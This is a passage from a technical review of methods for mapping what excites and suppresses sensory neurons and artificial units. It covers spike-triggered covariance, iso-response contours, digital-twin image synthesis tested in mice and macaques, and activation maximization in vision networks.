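Rust, Schwartz and colleagues reported the most surprising results in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields* (2005). They recorded 18 simple and 41 complex cells in anaesthetized macaques. They showed black and white bars at each cell's preferred orientation, with a new random pattern every 10 milliseconds, for 15 to 80 minutes, and collected an average of 55,000 spikes per cell. The standard model gives a simple cell one filter, but every simple cell had one to three additional excitatory filters. Many complex cells had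 more than the expected two filters, and one had seven excitatory and seven suppressive filters as well as a weak STA. In total, 41 of the 59 cells had suppressive filters. In cells that preferred one direction of motion, the suppressive filters typically matched motion in the opposite direction.

The contours of equal firing rate were still regular. For two excitatory or two suppressive filters found by STC, they were close to ellipses, so a weighted sum of squares described the response well. When one of the filters was the STA, the contours formed a crescent, as expected if the cell responds to only one sign of that filter's output. Some cells thus combined a simple cell's sensitivity to phase with a complex cell's tolerance of it, in proportions that depended on the filters' weights.

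Extra filters could be artefacts, so Rust and colleagues tested for this in several ways. In simulations, eye movements as large as those they estimated produced no spurious filters. They also played some of the filters back to the cells as movies. The energy model predicted only a weak response to the sixth excitatory filter of one complex cell, but the cell responded strongly, as the full model predicted. Adding a suppressive pattern to an excitatory one reduced the response, which the energy model also failed to predict. They attribute the difference from cats to having recorded more spikes. The number of significant filters rises with the amount of data, so the filter counts are lower bounds.

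STC can return many filters for a cell that responds to a single feature, if the cell tolerates shifts in that feature. Rust and colleagues simulated a complex cell that adds up five energy models at neighbouring positions, and STC returned filters much like the recorded ones. Such a cell tolerates shifts in position as well as phase, and that tolerance produces the extra filters. Rajan and Bialek (2013), in *Maximally Informative “Stimulus Energies” in the Analysis of Neural Responses*, give another example, a model auditory neuron that responds to the power in a band of frequencies over a period of time. If the period is long, STC finds many filters, all time-shifted copies of one filter. They propose looking for a single quadratic quantity $x^\top Kx$ instead of a list of filters. In tests on model neurons, they recovered the matrix $K$ even with completely natural stimuli.

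These descriptions partly predict responses to stimuli that the researchers did not use to fit them. In cats, according to Carandini, the filters predicted a complex cell's preferred orientation for drifting stripes to within 3.6° on average. Predictions of direction selectivity from several filters found with trained networks had a correlation of about 0.8 with measurements, compared with 0.47 for predictions from the STA. Models based on STC also predicted responses to natural images consistently better than the STA did, but for most complex cells they fell far short of what the noise in the recordings would allow. These results favour descriptions that include invariances, but the comparison is with an average and not with a preferred input, which would at least have had the right orientation.

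### Which stimuli the method permits

Making all stimuli of the same length equally probable is enough for the STA but not for the STC. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) illustrates why with stimuli spread evenly around a ring in two dimensions and a cell that fires only when the first component is large, whatever its sign. A point on the ring with a large first component must have a small second component, so the variance along the second direction is lower among the stimuli that precede spikes, even though the cell ignores that direction. Normally distributed stimuli avoid this problem because their components are independent.

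Samengo and Gollisch found a simple remedy for the problem in higher dimensions, which is to compare eigenvalues with the level that most of them share instead of with 1. This works because the variance changes by exactly the same amount in all irrelevant directions. Suppose 48-dimensional stimuli have a fixed length and are scaled so that the variance is 1 in each direction. If a cell has an STA of zero and the variance doubles along its single filter, each of the other 47 variances falls to 46/47, or about 0.98, because the total must be 48.

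Experimenters often compromise on the choice of stimulus. Rust and colleagues used black and white bars because bars with normally distributed brightness had too little contrast to make the cells fire enough. Black and white bars can produce false suppressive filters, so they rescaled the stimuli to correct for this. They also recorded six cells with both kinds of stimulus and found similar filters. Normally distributed stimuli also cause problems if neighbouring values are strongly correlated. *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli* gives a simulated example where no eigenvalue passes the usual test, although the variance along the cell's true feature differs clearly from what random spike trains produce.

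Photographs and films are far from meeting these conditions. One alternative is to look for *maximally informative dimensions*, the directions along which a stimulus's position carries the most information about whether the cell fires. This method works for any distribution of stimuli and detects changes of any kind, including those that leave the mean and variance the same. *Probing feature selectivity of neurons in primary visual cortex with natural stimuli* (2004) tested it on cat neurons and reported that natural stimuli gave filters as good as those from random noise, whereas simple averaging over natural stimuli distorted the filters of most of the cells that had an STA.

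The cost is a large amount of data and a search that easily gets stuck. Pillow and Simoncelli, in *Dimensionality reduction in neural models*, note that published examples at the time had recovered only one or two dimensions. They suggest a compromise that measures information from the mean and variance alone. If the stimuli before spikes have mean $m$ and variance $v$ along some direction, that direction scores

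$$\tfrac12\left(v-\ln v+m^2-1\right).$$

The rectified filter scores 0.92 and each filter of the energy model scores 0.15, so the method measures a shift in the mean and a rise in variance on the same scale. It is guaranteed to find the right filters only under the same stimulus conditions as STA and STC.

Cells in V2, the next visual area, are much more nonlinear than those in V1 and need so many parameters that STC would take an unrealistic amount of data, according to Hosoya, Sasaki and Ohzawa (2013) in *Estimating invariant dimensions in V2*. They therefore passed the images through a model of V1 and applied a form of STC to its outputs. In models fitted to existing recordings of 127 V2 cells, they found tolerance of shifts as large as the stimulus, rotations of 45° and doublings of size. The recordings came from a public dataset and the transformed patterns were never shown to the cells,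 so testing this tolerance directly would need new experiments.

### Holding a neuron's response constant

STC finds the relevant directions but is worse at showing exactly how a cell combines them. A classic test of whether a neuron adds its inputs is to present two stimuli separately and then together, and check whether the response to both equals the sum of the separate responses. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* points out that a neuron can fail this test just because it has a threshold or a maximum firing rate, even if it adds its inputs perfectly before either limit applies.

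The *iso-response method* avoids this by keeping the response fixed. *The iso-response method* (Gollisch and Herz, 2012) describes two model cells that respond identically when only one of two inputs is present. One cell applies an output function to $s_1+s_2$ and the other to $s_1^2+s_2^2$, with the functions chosen to make the single-input curves match. Suppose an input of strength 2 alone produces the chosen response. With both inputs equally strong, the first cell needs a strength of 1 for each, and the second needs 1.41. The combinations that give this response form a straight line for the first cell and a circle for the second. The output function does not affect these shapes, because every point on the curve has the same output.

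Finding such combinations requires a closed loop, in which a computer counts the spikes after each stimulus and uses the count to select the next one. Usually it fixes the ratio of the two inputs and adjusts their overall strength until the response matches the target, then moves to another ratio. *Disentangling Sub-Millisecond Processes within an Auditory Transduction Chain* describes an experiment on locusts in which the target was a spike on 70% of presentations. The search began at a sound level of 50 decibels and moved up or down in steps of 10.

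Gollisch and Herz review three experiments on the auditory receptor cells of locusts, which sit directly on the eardrum. The first tested whether a cell's firing rate depends on the peak amplitude of the eardrum's vibration, the vibration's energy or the average size of the pressure. The researchers played two pure tones together and found the combinations that made one cell fire 175 times per second. These combinations fell on an ellipse, as the energy hypothesis predicts, and did not fit the other two hypotheses. At other firing rates the ellipses were scaled copies of the first, so a contour measured at one response level gave the shape at the others, which is not guaranteed in general. The energy model also accurately predicted the cells' responses to broadband noise, a very different sound from the pairs of tones used to measure the contours.

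The second experiment used pairs of clicks less than a millisecond apart. At the shortest intervals the contours were almost straight, because the eardrum is still moving from the first click when the second arrives, and the amplitudes add. At longer intervals the contours were almost circular, because the eardrum's movement has died down but the cell's membrane still holds some electrical charge, and the clicks' energies add there. Changing the interval and the sign of the second click made it possible to separate the two stages and measure how fast each one decays, in fractions of a millisecond, from spikes alone. The third experiment matched two tones for their steady firing rate and then switched between them. The rate rose briefly after the switch, which showed that part of the cell's adaptation depends on the particular sound and not on how much the cell has been firing. Two stimuli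 that produce the same steady firing rate can therefore leave the cell in different states.

In the salamander retina, the two inputs were the contrasts in the two halves of a cell's receptive field. The cells respond to darkening. For most of them, the equal-response contour was roughly circular where both halves darkened and ran parallel to an axis where one half brightened, which means that brightening had little effect. A second group had a notch in the contour because they reached the target number of spikes with especially little contrast when both halves darkened equally. Among these stimuli, the preferred input for both groups is probably darkness in both halves, in which case it would not tell them apart. The notch disappeared when the target was the time of the first spike instead of the number of spikes, so whether two stimuli are equivalent to a neuron can depend on which aspect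 of its response the experimenter measures.

Horwitz and Hass (2012) applied the method to colour in macaque V1. Their stimuli varied along three axes, one for each type of cone photoreceptor. The equal-response set is a surface in this space, and it is flat if the neuron combines cone signals linearly. About half of the neurons had flat surfaces. Some of the others had cup-shaped surfaces, which indicate a preference for a narrow range of colours, and some had ellipsoidal surfaces, which indicate a response to modulation in every colour direction. *Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* extends the approach to how neurons combine colours at two neighbouring places.

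The method's weakness is that each experiment covers only two or three dimensions, chosen beforehand, and the contours contain no information about the rest. Gollisch and Herz therefore treat it as complementary to STC, which surveys many dimensions less precisely.

### Applying the methods to artificial units

Nothing in the mathematics of STA and STC depends on spikes. For an artificial unit, the activation $f(x)$ can weight each stimulus directly, which removes the noise of random spiking. If $x$ is normally distributed with variance 1 in every direction and $f$ does not grow too fast, then

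$$E[f(x)\,x]=E[\nabla f(x)],\qquad E\big[f(x)(xx^\top-I)\big]=E\big[\nabla^2 f(x)\big].$$

The left-hand sides are the STA and the change in the second moments, each multiplied by the mean activation. The right-hand sides are the unit's average gradient and its average Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In one dimension, the second-moment identity holds because the normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $\varphi''(x)=(x^2-1)\varphi(x)$, and integrating by parts twice moves both derivatives from $\varphi$ to $f$.

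The running examples agree with this result. The energy model has second derivatives of 2 along each filter and a mean activation of 2, so the variance along each filter rises by $2/2=1$. The rectified filter has an average gradient of ½ and a mean activation of 0.40, which gives the STA of 1.25. The Hessian of any quadratic unit is the same everywhere, so enough random stimuli recover the matrix $H$ exactly. Berkes and Wiskott's method then gives the preferred input and the flat directions. Noise is also useful in networks of rectified units, whose second derivatives are zero except at kinks. Differentiating twice at sampled points would return zero, but the average over noise includes the effect of the kinks.

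Averaging is also the weakness, because a unit that curves upward in one region and downward in another can have an average Hessian near zero. Many units in deep layers also hardly respond to noise at all, which is a more basic obstacle. The radial unit is a fair example, since Wang and Ponce found nearly round peaks in late units. With a width of 1 in 48 dimensions, its average activation over random stimuli is at most $2^{-24}$ of its peak, or about 0.00000006. For an image of 10,000 pixels, the bound is about $10^{-1505}$, so no sample of noise would contain a useful response. Even less extreme units could need an impractical number of images. Rust and colleagues required at least 50 spikes per stimulus dimension, which is equivalent to 500,000 responses for 10,000 pixels. If a unit is active on one noise image in a million, collecting that many responses would take 500 billion images.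 The images that did activate it might not resemble anything in its normal input.

Published applications to model units include simpler cases than this. Pillow and Simoncelli, for example, used about a million simulated spikes to analyse the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of four equations for how a nerve cell generates spikes. Many eigenvalues differed from 1, so even a system with a short, fully known formula can depend on many directions.

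There are two ways to adapt the method to deeper units. One is to treat the outputs of an earlier layer as the stimulus, as Hosoya and colleagues did. This leaves less nonlinearity to explain but describes the invariances in terms of that layer's units instead of pixels. The other is to add weak noise to an image that already activates the unit. The same identity then gives the average Hessian around that image, but like all local analysis, this cannot detect distant peaks.

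*Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* describes the iso-response method as a search for an input $x$ that minimizes the difference between $f(x)$ and a chosen value $c$, repeated from different starting points. The method doesn't require noise or a particular distribution of stimuli. Researchers can run a few hundred or thousand such trials on a neuron before the recording ends, but millions on an artificial network. They can also compute the gradient of $f$ for the network, so the search can change all the pixels at once instead of moving along two or three axes chosen in advance.

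## Synthesized images tested on living neurons

Because researchers can't compute the gradient of a living neuron's response, they run the gradient search on the neuron's digital twin. They then have to test the resulting images in the animal, since an image that excites the twin may not excite the neuron.

### The two-day loop

Ding and colleagues ran this loop in mice. On the first day they showed an awake mouse 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each, while a microscope recorded calcium signals from thousands of neurons in V1. They showed 5,000 once each to train the twin, and the other 100 ten times each to test it and to measure how much a neuron's response varies when the image stays the same.

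Overnight the researchers trained four copies of a network from different starting weights and averaged their predictions. The network uses the same three layers of image filters for all the neurons of one mouse and combines the filter outputs with weights specific to each neuron. Other parts of the network correct for eye position, pupil size and running speed, which also affect responses. On the second day the researchers found the same neurons again and showed the mice the synthesized images.

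The twin's score for each neuron is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the highest correlation possible given the neuron's noise. The median score was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so for a typical neuron the twin explains about half of the variation that a perfect model could explain.

The search for a neuron's preferred input takes 1,000 uphill steps in the twin and resets the image's average brightness and contrast after each one. The search for varied exciting inputs then starts from 20 copies of the preferred input, each with different noise added, and minimizes

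$$L=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\max\!\left(0.85-\frac{r_i}{r_{\text{pref}}},\;0\right)-\lambda\,\min_{i\neq j} d(I_i,I_j).$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the predicted response to the preferred input, and $d$ is the distance between two images' pixels within the neuron's receptive field. The first term is a penalty that is zero once every image reaches 85%. The second term rewards the distance between the two most similar images, because rewarding the average distance could produce a few tight clusters of near-duplicates. If the weight $\lambda$ is too large, images fall below 85%, so the researchers tried many values and kept the largest that held all 20 images above the threshold. They adapted the procedure from one Cadena and colleagues used in vision networks. On simulated cells, it correctly produced the same striped patch every time for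 simple cells and patches of different phases for complex cells.

### How the neurons responded

Ding and colleagues tested 500 neurons in eight mice. They chose most of the neurons at random from those whose 20 images differed a lot. On average, a neuron's set of images evoked 75% of its response to the preferred input, compared with the predicted 85%. Results were similar for a sample of neurons chosen without regard to invariance.

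An average over 20 images could hide some that failed. The researchers therefore tested 149 neurons from two mice, showing each neuron ten images 20 times each. Of these 1,490 images, 274 evoked responses significantly below 85%. Others may also have fallen below 85%, because 20 noisy repetitions cannot detect a small shortfall. The researchers calculated that a typical single image evokes a response between 64% and 73%. The twin thus somewhat overestimates the responses to these images, which is common when a search optimizes a model's predictions, because it also selects for the model's errors.

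Any image close enough to the preferred input might excite the neurons just as strongly, so these figures alone do not show that the neurons tolerate particular changes. The researchers therefore made two sets of control images that were closer to the preferred input, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied exciting inputs. One set changed the preferred input in random directions, and the other consisted of patches from photographs. In 318 neurons from five mice, the randomly changed images evoked 55% of the response to the varied exciting inputs, and the photograph patches evoked 63%. Both responses were a little under half of the response to the preferred input.

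So images farther from the preferred input activated the neurons more strongly than images closer to it. Someone who knew only the preferred input and assumed that the response falls with pixel distance would have ranked the images in the wrong order. This is unsurprising, because near a peak only a few directions barely change the response, and random changes rarely follow them.

### A receptive field with two parts

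For some neurons, the varied exciting inputs looked like those of simple or complex cells. For others, they looked like pieces cut from different places in one texture. Many neurons showed a kind of invariance that the researchers had not expected, which they call *bipartite invariance*. One part of the receptive field held the same pattern in all 20 images, while the other held a texture that could shift.

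To test this interpretation, they wrote it as a formula for making images:

$$I=m_V\,T+m_F\,P .$$

$P$ is the preferred input, $T$ is a random crop from a larger texture optimized for the neuron, and the masks $m_V$ and $m_F$ select the variable and fixed parts of the receptive field. The pixels that differed most among the 20 original images determined the variable part. In a simpler alternative model, the texture filled the whole receptive field, as it would for a cell that tolerates shifts everywhere.

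In the living neurons, images from the two-part formula evoked 86% of the response to the varied exciting inputs, while images with texture over the whole field evoked 31%. This matters because the formula is a much more useful description than a list of 20 examples. It requires only one image, one sheet of texture and the division between the two parts, and it can generate any number of new images to test. The preferred input contains both patterns but doesn't show that only one of them can move.

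Other manipulations show that a full response requires both parts. Blanking the fixed part of the preferred input reduced the response to 74%, while blanking the variable part reduced it to 33%. The variable part, which tolerates shifts, therefore contributes more to the response. In images made with the formula, replacing the fixed pattern with random patches from photographs lowered the response to 55%, and using another neuron's texture lowered it to 74%. Two alternative models, one with movable texture in both parts and one with no spatial division, produced images that looked less like the originals and activated the neurons less. Ding and colleagues concede that a strict division into two parts is a simple hypothesis that ignores interactions between them.

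The texture in the variable part was finer than the pattern in the fixed part for 77% of neurons, which suggested that the neurons respond to the edges of objects, where one texture meets another. The researchers took photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines, filled the bird and the background with different stripes, and ran crops of these images through the twin. For 99.1% of 1,200 neurons, the most activating crop contained an outline, whereas 83.3% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells preferred crops with a single set of stripes. Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) that the brain needs such signals to separate an object from its background. The evidence for this role comes from the twin, not from new recordings.

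### Searching photographs instead

A twin can also rank existing photographs. Ding and colleagues did this with their 41 million natural crops, after matching each crop's brightness and contrast to those of the preferred input. The 0.006% that passed the 85% threshold works out to an average of about 2,500 crops per neuron, but only 37% of neurons had more than 20, so a minority of neurons must account for most of them.

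Where the search found enough crops, they resembled the synthesized images, which suggests that the invariances also occur in natural scenes. But the crops varied less than the synthesized images, even though the researchers picked the 20 that differed most. For the other neurons, a list of the top 20 crops would include some that activate the neuron less. Differences among those crops could come from changes that the neuron tolerates or from changes that weaken its response, and the list alone would not show which.

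At the same rate, the 5,000 photographs used to train the twin would include an average of 0.3 per neuron above the 85% level. For most neurons, then, the training data probably contained no image as effective as those the twin later synthesized, so its predictions near the maximum were extrapolations. The best reason for showing the synthesized images to the animal is to test these extrapolations.

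### Continuous families of images

Twenty images are 20 points on or near a level set, and they don't show how to move from one to another while staying close to it. Averaging two of them may not produce another image that excites the cell. For example, the average of two striped patches with opposite phases is a uniform grey image, which does not excite a complex cell at all. The path that keeps the cell active is a circle through the space of images.

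Baroni, Bashiri and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Invariance Manifolds of Visual Sensory Neurons*, train a small network to produce the whole path. Its inputs are the position of a pixel and one or two extra numbers $z$, and its output is the brightness of that pixel. A fixed $z$ gives one image, and changing $z$ gives a continuous family, which they call an invariance manifold. Training rewards the twin's response to the images, plus a term of the form

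$$\log\frac{\text{average of } e^{s/\tau}\text{ over images with nearby } z}{\text{average of } e^{s/\tau}\text{ over images with distant } z},$$

where $s$ is the similarity of each of those images to the current one and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. Nearby values of $z$ should give similar images and distant values different ones, so the family spreads out smoothly along whatever changes the neuron tolerates.

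The method recovered the known invariances of simulated neurons. With two extra numbers in $z$, it produced the same image for a simple cell whatever the value of $z$. For a complex cell, one number controlled the phase and the other had no effect. For a cell that tolerates changes in both phase and orientation, each number controlled one of them, although the network had no prior information about either property. The result also depends on the range chosen for $z$ and on $\tau$. If $z$ runs along a line but the true family is a circle, the network learns only part of the circle. If $z$ runs around a circle but the tolerated changes have end points, the family may contain sudden jumps or go through the same changes twice. With one setting of $\tau$, the network missed the orientation invariance completely. In a twin of macaque V1, the method found phase invariance in complex cells that the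 researchers had identified with a separate measure.

*Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex* (Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues, 2025) uses these families to compare neurons. Two complex cells may differ only in the position and tilt of their patches. So the researchers learn a one-dimensional family for one neuron, then shift, rotate, stretch and shear all the images in that family together until they activate a second neuron as strongly as possible. The second neuron's average response to the transformed images, relative to its response to its own preferred input, measures how well the family fits.

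This measure is not symmetric. The single patch of a simple cell fully activates a suitably aligned complex cell, but the complex cell's family contains phases to which the simple cell does not respond. Comparing the two cells' preferred inputs would miss this difference. The method correctly sorted 36 simulated neurons into their six types. Among the 100 best-predicted neurons from two macaques, it found five groups. The two largest were simple and complex cells, while neurons in a smaller group preferred checkerboard-like textures and tolerated local changes in them. Bashiri and colleagues chose the number of groups partly by looking at the images, and they acknowledge that errors in assigning spikes to neurons could have produced the unusual groups. They did not show the images to the monkeys, which they say would be necessary to confirm the groups.

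One dimension seemed to be enough for macaque V1, but later visual areas may need more, and perhaps a different definition of invariance. Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, often respond more weakly to an object when it moves or changes size. Ding and colleagues point out that the ranking of objects by response strength still tends to stay the same. A search for equal responses would classify such a neuron as intolerant of changes in size, even though its ranking of objects does not change.

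### What suppresses a neuron

All of these searches start at the top of the response range, so they miss the features that suppress neurons with a raised baseline.

Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, studied such neurons in macaque V1 and in V4, a mid-level visual area. They trained twins on responses to thousands of photographs and kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the twins predicted well enough. For each neuron, they ranked 1.2 million photographs and synthesized a least exciting input by running the usual search to minimize the response instead of maximizing it.

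The least activating photographs resembled one another about as much as the most activating ones did, according to a similarity measure fitted to human judgements. A V1 neuron might prefer stripes of one orientation and be suppressed by another orientation, spacing or texture. In V4, the suppressing images shared particular contours, colours or textures. For a simulated simple cell, however, the least activating images had its preferred stripes at another phase, and for a simulated complex cell they had nothing obvious in common.

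The recordings support the twin's predictions at both ends of the response range. For each neuron, the researchers chose the photograph with the lowest predicted response from 75 or 150 test photographs that the monkeys had seen. Neurons with a raised baseline usually responded weakly to it, below their baseline. For neurons that rarely fire, the twin could not predict which image would give the weakest response, because most images produced almost no response.

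They also tested how well the two extremes describe a neuron. They gave each of about 200,000 images two coordinates, its similarity to the neuron's most activating image and its similarity to the least activating one. For V4 neurons with graded responses, a linear function of these coordinates explained 23% of the variation in the twin's predicted responses on average, compared with 4% when they replaced both extremes with random images. Replacing either extreme alone also made the predictions worse, so a preferred input predicts more when paired with its opposite. The pair still left about three quarters of the variation unexplained, so similarity to the two extremes is far from a full description. Another objection, raised in a public review of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, is that it remains unclear what the suppressing axes are and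 how they arise.

### Descriptions of monkey neurons in words

Viewers have to work out for themselves what a set of images has in common. *Letting the neural code speak* uses a language model to do this instead, with twins of the same two areas. For each neuron, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions of the 15 most activating and the 15 least activating photographs, then condensed each set of captions into a short description. It was instructed to identify the features that excite or suppress the neuron and its invariances, such as changes of material, lighting or viewpoint that leave the response much the same.

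An image generator then made new pictures from each description, and a search rotated, resized and shifted them to suit the neuron. The test was whether the twin's response to the best picture fell in the top or bottom 5% of its responses to natural images. Random photographs went through the same adjustments for comparison.

| Area and direction | Neurons passing with the description | Neurons passing with random photographs |
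|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppressing | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, exciting | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppressing | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the neurons, but the top 5% is easier to reach than the 85% level in mice. In the mouse twin, only 0.17% of natural crops exceeded even 64% of the preferred response, so an image at the 95th percentile can fall well short of the maximum. With a stricter threshold of the top 1%, 84.4% of V4 neurons and 80.6% of V1 neurons still passed.

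The test is less informative about the invariances in the descriptions. It counts only the best picture for each neuron, so a description that wrongly allowed any background could pass if one picture happened to have a suitable background. Checking an invariance would require varying only the property in question and finding that every picture activates the neuron. In one example with the opposite problem, the description of a V4 neuron correctly named an eye-like shape, but the generated pictures did not reflect the neuron's tolerance of different background colours.

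Invariance may also be related to the weak result for suppression in V1. The paper suggests that a neuron can fail to respond for many unrelated reasons, and one description may not cover them all. V1 features such as an exact orientation are also hard to describe in words or to draw from a description. The monkeys never saw the generated pictures, and the V4 responses to them were predicted by the twin. The twin and the models that wrote the captions and drew the pictures were probably all trained on similar photographs, which could inflate the agreement between them. Random photographs did much worse when tested on the same twin, so similar training data cannot explain the whole effect.

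### Do the invariances belong to the neuron or to the twin?

A twin is a trained network with its own quirks, and a search inside it may reveal those instead of the neuron's properties. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this concern. The researchers trained eight twins on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, changing only the design of the part that processes the image. Two of the twins predicted the neurons' activity almost equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533. The researchers then froze each twin and trained a simple classifier to tell eight orientations apart from its internal activity. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time with one of these two twins and 61.4% with the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

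This is a strong reason not to treat a twin's internal units as a model of the cortex. It is a weaker reason to doubt the varied exciting inputs, which depend only on how the twin's predicted response changes with the image, because two networks can compute the same function with different internal parts. But twins that are similarly accurate on ordinary scenes may still make different predictions for unusual images, and Lima and colleagues note that such twins may fail on different kinds of stimulus. They did not synthesize images, so their results don't show how often this happens.

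Ding and colleagues repeated their synthesis with new starting weights, a different network design, a start from pure noise and the continuous method of Baroni and colleagues. For 97 neurons, the new images closely resembled the originals. In the macaque study by Bashiri and colleagues, families of images learned in one twin activated the same neurons in a second twin 89% as strongly as that twin's own families did. Such agreement rules out quirks of a single network, but both networks could still have learned the same errors from the same recordings.

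In a stricter comparison, Ding and colleagues built two twins for each of three mice, one from responses to photographs and the other from responses to films. The two gave similar images for the same neuron, and images from the film-based twin evoked 80% of the preferred response in the living neurons. But the twins' scores for how much a neuron's images differ from one another correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.66 for their bipartite invariance scores. The form of a neuron's invariance therefore seems more reliable than its measured degree, and small differences in degree between neurons deserve little trust.

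Some evidence comes from wiring data, which were not used to train the twin. The MICrONS dataset combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with an electron-microscope reconstruction of the connections between the same neurons. Ding and colleagues compared 706 connected pairs with pairs whose branches ran close together without connecting. Connected neurons had more similar preferred inputs and more similar varied exciting inputs, so both descriptions were related to wiring. The receiving neuron also tended to be more invariant than the sending neuron, as Hubel and Wiesel's model of complex cells suggests. However, the average increase in invariance was only slightly larger for connected pairs (0.16) than for the others (0.14), and the pairs involved only 19 sending neurons.

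The direct way to answer the objection is still to record how the living neurons respond, and not every result was tested this way. The mouse experiments tested the varied exciting inputs and the two-part formula on living neurons. The evidence for the continuous families, the ranked photographs of the macaque studies and the verbal descriptions comes from digital twins, apart from the recorded responses to the test photographs.

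Even the experiments on living neurons detect one kind of error better than the other. If the twin wrongly predicts that a neuron tolerates some change, the synthesized images will include that change and the neuron will respond weakly. But if the twin wrongly predicts that a change will weaken the response, the search will avoid that change, so no synthesized image will reveal the mistake. The control images show that the twin is right about many changes that reduce the response, but they sample only a few of the possible changes. A set of varied exciting inputs can therefore establish that a neuron tolerates certain changes, but it may leave out others that the neuron also tolerates.

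## Experiments on the single best image in vision networks

In an artificial vision network, researchers can search for the best image using the unit itself instead of a digital twin, so the image they find does activate the unit. It is still uncertain how much a person can learn from this image about the unit's response to other inputs. Researchers have studied this by altering networks, by proving what an ideal search could guarantee, and by testing people.

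### The case for the preferred input

Activation maximization needs only a network and a unit. It doesn't require collecting data or guessing which changes the unit might tolerate, and it produces one picture that anyone can look at. With the settings in *Feature Visualization*, each search takes 2,560 steps, which is little compute for a few units but adds up across a whole network. Searching for each of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier also called Inception-V1, would take about 18 million steps. One pass over its 1.28 million training images gives the top-activating examples for every unit at once.

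A stronger argument is that the search can separate what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Photographs of a dog's eyes nearly always include the rest of its face, so if a unit's top-activating photographs all show dogs' faces, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the face or only to the eyes. A search that starts from noise doesn't have to produce the rest of the face if the eyes are enough to activate the unit.

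The search can also find inputs that no dataset contains. Researchers can ask which image would activate two units together, or how an existing image would have to change to activate one more unit. They can also follow how a unit's preferred input changes during training.

### From noise to legible pictures

Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. As Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) recall in *Don't trust your eyes*, they hoped that the resulting pattern would be a good first approximation to what a unit does. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses their formulation, which looks for

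$$x^*=\arg\max_x f(x)$$

by repeating the step

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla f(x),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The search usually finds only a local maximum, so the result depends on the starting image, the step size and when the search stops.

In modern image networks, this plain search produces mostly fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but shows nothing recognizable. *Feature Visualization* traces part of the problem to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Most progress between 2009 and 2017 came from regularizers, which suppress the noise, but each of them also affects what the picture shows.

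One approach penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image after every step. This removes noise, but it also discourages real edges. Another approach randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so the search favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. Shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5° were enough to make the images much clearer. But the image then looks robust to small shifts whether or not the unit is, which is a drawback for studying invariances.

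A third approach restricts the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. These images look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second network. In the extreme case, a search that allows only real photographs is a dataset search, which again makes it hard to distinguish what activates the unit from what often appears alongside it. The argument that optimization isolates causes is therefore strongest for lightly regularized images, which are the hardest to interpret.

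Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed how the search moves by representing the image as the strengths of its spatial frequencies instead of as pixels, and scaling these so that fine detail no longer dominated. This leaves the maxima where they were but can change which one the search reaches. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies a version of this technique to the sparse-autoencoder features of an image network.

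### One facet at a time

A picture that activates a unit can still mislead, because the unit may respond to other things too. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges this and calls what the picture shows one "facet" of the unit. A unit for the class "dog" should respond both to close-ups of dogs' faces and to dogs seen from the side, but a single search will probably return only one of these. Dataset examples have an advantage here because they vary naturally and can include images that activate the unit less strongly.

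In 2016, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune proposed multifaceted feature visualization. They looked for diverse examples in the dataset and started a separate search from each, so that each search would end at a different facet of the feature. In principle, this suits a unit whose activation has several separate peaks. Olah and colleagues judged that the method had limited success and proposed a simpler one.

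Their method optimizes several images together and adds a reward for being different. For each image, it computes a matrix $G$ whose entry $G_{ij}$ is large when channels $i$ and $j$ of a layer are active in the same places. This is a rough summary of the image's texture and style. The added *diversity term* is

$$C=-\sum_a\sum_{b\neq a}\frac{G_a\cdot G_b}{\|G_a\|\,\|G_b\|},$$

which is higher when the images' matrices are less alike. With this term, the images for one unit showed several kinds of balls. Those for another showed cats and foxes but also cars, a mixture that a single image had hidden.

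The diversity term can also introduce differences unrelated to the unit. Olah and colleagues found that eyes sometimes appeared only to make the images differ. The objective also rewards difference and activation together without setting a minimum activation, so two images may differ because the unit tolerates the change or because the reward for difference outweighed some loss of activation. Searches designed to find invariances, such as that of Cadena and colleagues, avoid this ambiguity by requiring every image to stay above an activation threshold.

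### Altered networks and a check on ordinary ones

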